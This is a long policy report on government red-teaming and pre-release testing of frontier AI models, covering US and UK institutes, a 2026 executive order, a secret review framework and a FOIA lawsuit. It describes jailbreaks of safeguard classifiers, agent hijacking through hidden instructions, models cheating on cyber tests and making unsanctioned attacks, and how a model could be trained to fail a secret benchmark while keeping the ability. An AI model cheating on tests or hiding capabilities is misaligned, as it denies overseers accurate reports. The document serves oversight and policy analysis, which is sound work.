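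| Kind of access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not yet in use | Prototypes | Several early versions of its classifiers |
| Models with reduced safeguards | Versions that refuse little; single protections switched off on request | A range from no protection to full protection |
| Internal documents | Policy on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses, lists of prohibited requests |
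| Signals from inside the system | The written reasoning of the models that monitor users | Classifier scores as the tests ran |
| Account bans | Switched off for the testers | Not mentioned |

The classifier's scores save testers a lot of time by showing which rewordings of a blocked request lower its confidence and are therefore worth pursuing. Someone outside the company, who sees only that the reworded request is still blocked, learns almost nothing. The unprotected versions help with grading because testers can compare a model's answer after a bypass with its answer without safeguards. This shows whether the bypass spoiled the answer's quality, as some do.

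The tests were a good way to find flaws, but this access also makes them a poor way to estimate how often criminals would find the same ones. OpenAI points out that real attackers would lack the inside information and could have their accounts banned, so some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to reach.

### What the testers found

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. In certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites where the customer was logged in.

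The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. A conventional security tester might have stopped at the first conclusion, and an AI specialist might never have found the software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

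AISI's work on biological misuse lasted longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, its team attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team attacked again. The two met roughly once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to software changes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and more training for the classifiers. OpenAI says it "triaged" the reports, meaning it sorted them by urgency, but doesn't say it fixed every problem in them.

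Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The testers found that planted text could mislead early versions and that disguised requests could get past them. They also found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. After one of these, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because blocking that attack alone would have left them open to similar ones. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and in September Anthropic was still using one of the attacks it produced to strengthen the filters.

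Across both companies, the AI Security Institute counts dozens of weaknesses found in its biosecurity tests.

### Who told the public

Nearly all the public detail comes from the companies. The AI Security Institute published a few paragraphs confirming that it had received non-public tools and safeguard details, and referred readers to the companies' posts. CAISI did much the same on 25 September in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

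So the companies being tested wrote the main account of how the testing went. To their credit, both admitted to serious flaws, but neither said how many of the reported weaknesses remained unfixed or how severe they were.

OpenAI also reported that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban anyone trying to develop one. That is a reasonable inference from the number of warnings, but the tests could not confirm it because OpenAI had switched off the bans.

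### Why the reports could be so complete

The government had little to hide from the companies in this work, because any flaws were in the companies' own products and most of the confidential material, such as the safeguard designs, already belonged to them. Anthropic also supplied lists of requests its model should refuse, so testers could demonstrate a bypass without using secret knowledge of weapons.

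In a hypothetical case, an AISI tester suspects that a developer's filter checks what users type but not the files they upload. She puts a request from the developer's list in a file, and the model answers it. That afternoon she sends the developer the file, the settings and the time of the test. An engineer repeats the test, finds that a recent update disconnected the filter from the upload tool, and has a fix ready the next day. The tester tries 50 other requests from the list, and the filter blocks them all. A month later the developer can describe the flaw publicly because it has been fixed.

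Suppose a government chemist tests the same model in a classified environment. She asks how to solve a production problem that held up a foreign weapons programme, which she knows about only from intelligence reports. The model proposes a solution that she recognises as correct. Her question would reveal what the intelligence service had learned, and a weapon maker who saw her confirmation would know that the answer works. She therefore writes her report on a secure network, and another official has to decide what can leave it.

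Three weeks later the developer receives one sentence saying that the model gives significant help with a stage of producing a certain class of chemical. The developer's engineers can't repeat the test. They can tighten the filter for the whole class, which will also block people who make pesticides or medicines, and send the new version back to the chemist. If she reports that it still fails, they have only the original sentence to work from. The public may learn only that testing took place.

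NNSA worked with Claude for about a year before it could give Anthropic a list of risk indicators, because it faced much the same obstacle, whereas OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent in a day. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly developers can fix the problems that safeguard testing finds, because some of those also required deep changes.

### The agreements behind the tests

The American side of this work is based on memoranda of understanding from August 2024, in which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to joint research and access to their models. NIST said at the time that its institute would work closely with the British one to give the companies feedback, and the institute did so the following year.

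The Trump administration kept the memoranda but renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's instructions and its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither the spokesperson nor NIST said which terms had changed.

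The fullest public summary is one row of a table in slides that NIST (2026) presented in March. It gives three terms:

- CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release.
- It shares its results confidentially, so that developers can improve their safeguards and both sides can improve the tests.
- Developers waive their terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers to jailbreak a model or probe it for security flaws.

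In the same slides, NIST appears to count three memoranda with frontier developers, although it had announced only the two with Anthropic and OpenAI and does not name the third. CAISI also has a memorandum with AISI, and separate research agreements with test builders such as METR, Scale AI and SecureBio give CAISI access to private question sets.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of named developers to five. These agreements also cover testing before and after release, and joint research. According to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), Microsoft said it would work with CAISI to develop shared data sets and working methods for testing its models, and that it had signed a similar agreement with AISI. By then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI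 the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

Reports differ on how much of the testing is classified. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* states that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing, which allows it without promising it for any particular model. NIST's wording is the safer guide. If a developer places a model in a classified environment, its engineers could face the same delays as in the chemist's case, even with a signed agreement to share information.

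CAISI counts more than 40 completed evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. NIST did not list them, break them down by company or subject, or say how many took place before a model's release. An automated run lasting a few days and a two-month red-teaming exercise might each count as one evaluation.

### How the TRAINS Taskforce takes part

CAISI has its own specialists in machine learning and computer security, but it can't employ an expert on every weapon, so it draws on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. They may join CAISI's model evaluations, and they regularly send feedback through the taskforce. The members also agreed to lend equipment and to work together on developing new tests and attacking models. According to NIST, the taskforce's subjects include critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as cyber, biological, chemical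 and nuclear risks.

The taskforce also passes its findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", which the March slides list as one of its three goals. If testers find that an unreleased model is very good at breaking into networks, the agencies that defend American networks would want to know, as would those that break into foreign ones. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards, hoping to improve those safeguards, may therefore also be showing intelligence agencies how they could use the model.

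NIST's public descriptions of TRAINS cover its members and aims, but not any specific test. Outsiders can't tell how often the agencies' experts take part or whether their feedback has changed a model.

### What the agreements leave unknown

Neither CAISI nor the companies have published the full memoranda, and there was reportedly an order to remove the May 2026 announcement. The public summaries omit several important terms: how long before release a developer must provide a model, what happens if the two sides disagree about a danger, and whether a company can veto what CAISI publishes.

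OpenAI has been more open about its contracts with private testers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from them. Private testers must get written approval before publishing, and anything an unreleased model produces counts as OpenAI's confidential information. METR (2025) worked under such terms when it reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI had to approve its public account of the review.

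If the government memoranda contain a similar clause, a company could stop CAISI from publishing a finding about its model. They may not contain one, since a government has more bargaining power than a small research organisation. Releasing the memoranda's terms on publication would show whether companies have this power, without revealing anything about a model.

### Whether dependence softens the findings

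A tester who needs a company's permission to test again has a reason to be lenient. Earlier research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Government testers are better protected than academics because CAISI's agreements waive the terms of service and taxpayers fund both institutes, but they still depend on developers for access to the next model.

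AISI's record is the best evidence against the objection. In April 2026 it reported that six hours of expert work had produced a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, and AISI said so publicly. OpenAI released the model after saying that its outside testers had confirmed the fix.

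Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) treats the lack of verification by AISI as proof that the system is broken, because the public had only OpenAI's word for the result and OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI. That is a fair complaint about AISI's lack of power, but it isn't evidence that AISI softened its report. AISI disclosed that it hadn't verified the result of OpenAI's updates. A tester anxious to please OpenAI could have reported the jailbreak and the updates and left that out.

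AISI has published other findings unfavourable to developers. When it measured how often models cheated in its cyber tests, it named each model, and the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. In December 2025 the UK government announced that AISI had found a bypass for every system it had tested. AISI put GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in the headline of its September 2026 post. There is no public sign that a developer has cut off either institute because of a harsh finding. AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* links this to access being restricted to American organisations.

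All of this evidence comes from what AISI chose to publish, so it can't rule out worse findings that stayed private. Geoffrey Irving admitted to TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with companies, which is a reason to suspect that such findings exist.

The American record is less reassuring. CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and NIST publicised in the March slides how much more vulnerable Chinese models were to hijacking, but American partners receive their results in confidence. CAISI's dependence on American developers for access could explain the difference, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But the AI Action Plan specifically asks for published evaluations of Chinese models, which would explain it equally well. Critics quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) fear that CAISI could mute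 its findings in deference to industry, though the pressure they have in mind would come through the White House.

The objection is much weaker for private reports than for public ones. A company wants to hear about a flaw before an attacker finds it, so a tester gains goodwill by being thorough. The companies' enthusiasm in September 2025 fits this, since they were getting expert security work from governments and kept control of most of what the public heard about it. Any softening probably affects what testers publish and when. Someone with access to both the private and public reports, such as an inspector or a parliamentary committee meeting in private, could compare them.

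Some proposals would make testers less dependent on developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. AISI came close to reporting this for GPT-5.5, but the finding had no consequences. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends fixing access rights before a review begins, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access once the results look bad.

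OpenAI is now trying something similar with private evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work with its unreleased models, source code, training data and engineers. It plans to report the results publicly. OpenAI made this commitment under a voluntary accord with the White House, so it still decides how long the access lasts.

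Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described an earlier investigation at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. As an easier improvement, CAISI and AISI could attach a similar statement to every result they publish, and say whether the company or the government had asked for each cut.

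## The US classified cyber benchmark of 2026

CAISI and AISI could send OpenAI and Anthropic detailed reports in 2025 because the flaws they found were in the companies' own products. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told security agencies to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its contents may stay secret even from the companies whose models are tested. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for early access.

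### What section 3 of the order says

The testing rules in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create the benchmark and set the threshold, in consultation with White House officials and NIST. NSA's director decides what counts as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

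The order tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It doesn't say who decides what is appropriate, or whether a developer gets a full report, a score or just a yes or no. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order also doesn't define a covered frontier model.

The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The two sides also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

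Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as ending when the model is released. A developer could give a model to the government on 1 March and to its trusted partners on 31 March, then wait until summer to sell it to the public.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. The White House had also retreated from a tougher draft, which the technology news site TNW describes as a mandatory 90-day review. Trump called off signing an earlier order because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

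That last clause limits only how officials may read section 3, so an agency can still use a different law to stop a model. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review took 45 days could not sue for breach of the 30-day limit.

### What NSPM-11 adds

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced Biden's scheme for classified testing. It directed agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". It also gave NSA and the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies through NSA's AI Security Center. The partners might attack models together, share intelligence about threats or help companies vet their staff.

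The White House set the same deadline for standard methods of testing the AI systems that national security agencies use. Officials may publish these methods "where appropriate" and may classify them. The memorandum also asked for a plan, due a month earlier, that included a test range for national security uses of AI. Agencies must make sure that no company can switch off or alter a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

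Together, the two documents make NSA both a judge of dangerous models and an eager customer for them. At a conference in August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies NSA was talking to or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy inside a classified network. Defense One also cites a New York Times report that NSA was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

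### What officials told Anthropic in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and long before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market. It used export-control law, which lets the government require a licence before technology goes to foreigners. The law also treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to the technology as an export.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could only be sure of complying by disabling both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised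 other developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials described their evidence only orally. They believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. It said the method had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass.

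Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the report apparently came from Amazon. The article calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the evidence sound weak. Its argument also overlooks that, even if the flaws in the demonstration were trivial, officials could reasonably have worried about what the same trick would reveal in more important code. Officials may also have withheld classified evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether the case was weak or whether officials had a strong one they declined to explain, and Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell on 12 June either.

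The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for technology reaching people who should not have it. Lutnick also wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune. Neither phrase identifies a flaw or a test result. The German broadcaster DW reports that a letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, listed commitments Anthropic had made, including to detect and address security risks proactively.

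The new benchmark would not have settled the argument over Fable, because it measures capability and the June dispute was about safeguards.

OpenAI also faced pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July. When officials presented their voluntary framework that August, the companies had recently seen how releases might be restricted without one. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. There is no public evidence that officials have threatened a company for declining to join, though the events of June probably made threats unnecessary.

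### A finished framework that nobody may read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Staff went through it with companies the next day, and those that attended agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration said it did not plan to publish the text.

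It did not name the participants either. Forlini (2026), also in Fortune, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft attended the meeting, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Their attendance does not show that any of them agreed to hand over a model.

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model must be closed (kept on the developer's own servers), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with restricted staff access and detailed logs. Officials reportedly wanted models as close to their public form as possible, and several parts of the administration would take part.

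The framework excludes open models, even though the order defines coverage by cyber capability alone. If an open model and a closed model were equally good at breaking into networks, the framework would cover only the closed one, which its developer can still withdraw. Officials may have excluded open models because restricting a model does little once anyone can download it, and the framework reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. But that doesn't explain why officials would not want to test an open model before release, when its developer could still decide not to release it.

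The only publicly confirmed submission came from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. He called the process "productive". According to CBS News, neither companies nor officials have to publish a review's results or even say that it took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the White House in a letter to release the framework. Its staff member Tim Harper told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government was interpreting the law. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

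### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of presidential power, tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release federal records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. On 7 August the group wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it asked for an itemised index of anything the agencies withheld. Protect Democracy (2026) says in a court declaration that it also asked for expedited processing, which obliges an agency to decide within ten days whether to speed up a request.

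The group sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives its reasons, arguing that officials are choosing which companies may release products, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or the public. The complaint refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The group wanted a court order releasing the unclassified records by 30 September (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

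On 15 September it narrowed the request to four kinds of record: the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal basis, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order also set up. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. The table follows the summary of the government's letter and index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

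| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal or legal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal or legal communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners are cleared | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

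The index of secret documents shows that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework, so the practice came before the written rules. According to the index, the partners come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. The only legal basis the government cited was a draft order written nine days before Trump signed the final one. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

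The claim of national security is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement to Axios in August. The official implied that the framework was not classified, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Perhaps officials classified part of the text, or did so later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows them to classify a document even after somebody has requested it, if a senior official is personally involved.

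Bot Mutiny reported on 6 November that it had found no ruling on the exemptions in the case documents, and no later ruling is known. The judge can read the records in private and order the release of any part that the exemptions don't cover. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the benchmark's questions would probably stay secret, since seven pages about procedure wouldn't need to include them.

### What a developer can learn from a yes or no

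Suppose a developer has its own cyber test of 200 tasks, half of which involve finding flaws in software and half breaking through simulated networks. Over a year the developer submits three models, and each time the government says only whether the model is covered.

| Model | Software flaws found | Networks broken | Average on the developer's test | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 45% | Not covered |
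| B | 80% | 40% | 60% | Not covered |
| C | 85% | 65% | 75% | Covered |

If NSA's benchmark measures the same skills and the threshold doesn't change, the developer can infer that a model weaker than B at both kinds of task is probably not covered, and that one stronger than C at both probably is. If NSA also weighs the two skills equally, the threshold corresponds to an average score between 60% and 75%. Submitting a fourth model that scores about 67% would roughly halve that range, and three well-chosen submissions would narrow it to about two percentage points. The developer could submit versions of one model saved at different stages of training instead of waiting for new products.

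The range of 60% to 75% would be much less precise than it looks. On a test of 200 tasks, each average has a margin of error of about six points, so the range could really be 54% to 81%. The equal weighting is also a guess. The answers the developer received also fit a rule in which NSA looks only at software flaws, with a threshold between 80% and 85%, or only at networks, with a threshold between 40% and 65%.

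The developer's next model, D, finds 90% of the flaws but breaks only 35% of the networks, for an average of 62.5%. D is covered if the rule is based on software flaws, not covered if it is based on networks, and in the uncertain range if it is based on the average. The developer can't tell from its three submissions which rule applies.

NSA could also move the threshold, since the order requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" the process. Or it could test models with a larger computing budget than the developer uses, which matters because AISI has warned that small budgets understate cyber abilities.

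Planning a safeguard is harder still, because the developer can't tell from the label "covered" which skill put C over the line. If it was skill with networks, the developer could limit what C's agents may do on machines they don't have permission to use. If it was skill with software flaws, the developer could filter requests to search other people's code for weaknesses. Doing both might drive away the security firms that use the model for defence.

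Knowing the exact threshold would not solve this, because it defines where government scrutiny begins, not what protection is enough. If NSA tests models with their safeguards off, no filter will change C's result. The order doesn't list any safeguards that a covered model must have. The developer's engineers would find it far more useful to be told, in one unclassified sentence, that C crossed the threshold on networks but not on software flaws.

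### Reasons for keeping the benchmark secret

A developer that knew the tasks could avoid the review by training its model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. Secrecy makes this much harder but doesn't rule out gaming. For example, a developer could submit a dozen saved versions of a model and release the strongest one that comes back "not covered". To prevent this, NSA would have to limit the number of submissions or treat them as a series.

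Published scores could help attackers choose which model to use or which developer to steal from. The names of trusted partners are similarly sensitive because each partner has early access to a powerful model, and a spy who wanted the model could look for the partner with the weakest security.

The tests may also reveal the government's own methods, since a realistic benchmark might include software flaws that NSA has kept secret and its techniques for exploiting them. If the reported work with Mythos against foreign networks influenced the tasks, anyone who read them could learn which systems NSA cares about.

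These are good reasons for hiding test questions and detailed results, but much weaker reasons for hiding who may apply, how long a review takes or what a company should submit. The order describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests officials could do the same here by publishing a measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review.

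The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read a key's length off a design, whereas a model's ability to attack networks has to be tested. Computing power is easy to measure, but a small model trained for security work could fall below a limit based on it. One likely example is 3.5 Flash Cyber, from Google's line of smaller models, which Google gave to the government before releasing it in July. Still, even with a crude public measure, many small companies would know they could stop worrying.

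### What the secrecy costs

AISI disclosed that it had set up its July tests badly, so outsiders could take the mistake into account. A classified benchmark can contain the same kinds of mistake. If NSA's engineers accidentally leave a shortcut in a simulated network, a mediocre model will look dangerous, and if they stop the runs too early, they will underestimate what a dangerous model can do. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Budd, cites press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. If those reports are correct, outsiders also couldn't compare NSA's results with new ones from CAISI.

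Secret results can also become public in distorted form. In June Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The claim spread widely after The Economist cited it. The magazine's defence editor later cited an unnamed US official who said Warner had misunderstood and the work was a test of the security of internal networks (Defense One, 2026). Both versions could be partly true, since a security test can succeed in breaking in. Without a published result, readers could not check either account.

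Companies outside the process are at a disadvantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft and could suggest changes, while firms that officials didn't invite to the August meeting had to rely on leaks. A small company that expects its next model to be unusually good at cyberattacks may want to set aside a month for the review and build secure storage for the model, but it can't plan for either without knowing the rules. The sources for Axios' *Scoop* expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out, which would spare them the work but could keep them from getting any advice.

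In July, the Congressional Research Service also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. The leaked rules on logs and secure storage suggest that officials took this risk seriously, but outsiders can't judge whether the protection is adequate.

### Outside assessors with clearances

Much of the argument over errors is about who checks NSA. The order says NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a model passes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving NSA both jobs, and objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. If NSA chose a poor test and applied it faithfully, the results would look consistent but be wrong.

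Kosiba's remark strengthens the objection. Developers are asked for early access only to covered models, and NSA wants access to all models, so it has some reason to set the threshold low. There's no evidence that it has, and an outside check would make it easier to show that it hadn't.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations that the government pays for but that universities or nonprofits run. It names four candidates:

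- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

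That existing relationship is also the proposal's weak point, because the centres are independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes NSA, sponsors all four. NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be a poor choice to check NSA's work. The others would be better choices, particularly if they tested the same models before seeing NSA's results and reported any disagreement to Congress as well as to the Pentagon.

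Assessors with clearances could see the questions, so the proposal avoids the usual conflict between checking a test and keeping it secret. It would do less for developers, who would still learn only what officials thought appropriate. A second proposal, from the Federation of American Scientists, might help companies waiting to be chosen as trusted partners. Under it, NIST would consult NSA and CISA, then publish selection criteria based on what a partner does. A regional water company could then see whether it qualified for early access without learning anything about the benchmark.

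## Why the US testing centre stopped publishing model assessments

Outsiders can trust a classified test such as NSA's more easily when a civilian body publishes results on similar models. CAISI published such results until June 2026, when White House officials reportedly asked it to stop. It was publishing again by mid-July, but both models it has publicly assessed since then are Chinese.

### What CAISI used to publish

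In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, using 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. It could publish the scores without revealing the questions.

The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Testers also simulated agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions, and hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared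 with 8% for the American models.

A company choosing a model to handle its email could act on those results without knowing anyone at CAISI. DeepSeek could also use them to decide what to fix.

Some of the conclusions went further than the evidence. NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but it based this on a single American model, which cost 35% less for similar performance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a political judgement that benchmarks don't measure. Because CAISI had published its results, readers could distinguish them from Lutnick's opinion.

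The centre once published results on American models as well. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it reported on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it had run with AISI. The only model evaluations NIST lists among the centre's publications from then until early June 2026 are of DeepSeek's models. The latest, from spring 2026, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

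### From April to November 2026

Much of what is known about the halt comes from anonymous sources. The main accounts are a Wall Street Journal article from June, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*; Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July; and the Associated Press report of 8 November, published in English by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

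| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days | Several outlets report his removal; unnamed officials linked it to the feud with Anthropic |
| May | The Commerce Department removed its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Transformer reports the removal; unnamed sources say the White House ordered it |
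| June | Officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources only |
| July | CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models | The assessments themselves |
| August | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned, and Congress began asking why the reports had stopped | Public confirmation of the resignation; the Associated Press for the questions |
| November | News emerged that CAISI staff had been told to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

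The May announcement came out a day after reports that the administration was considering advance clearance for new models, as Axios noted. The Journal's sources said CAISI had to take the announcement down while officials finished Executive Order 14409. The agreements remained in effect, and CAISI continued testing models privately.

The same sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together. She neither confirmed nor denied the request in her quoted statement.

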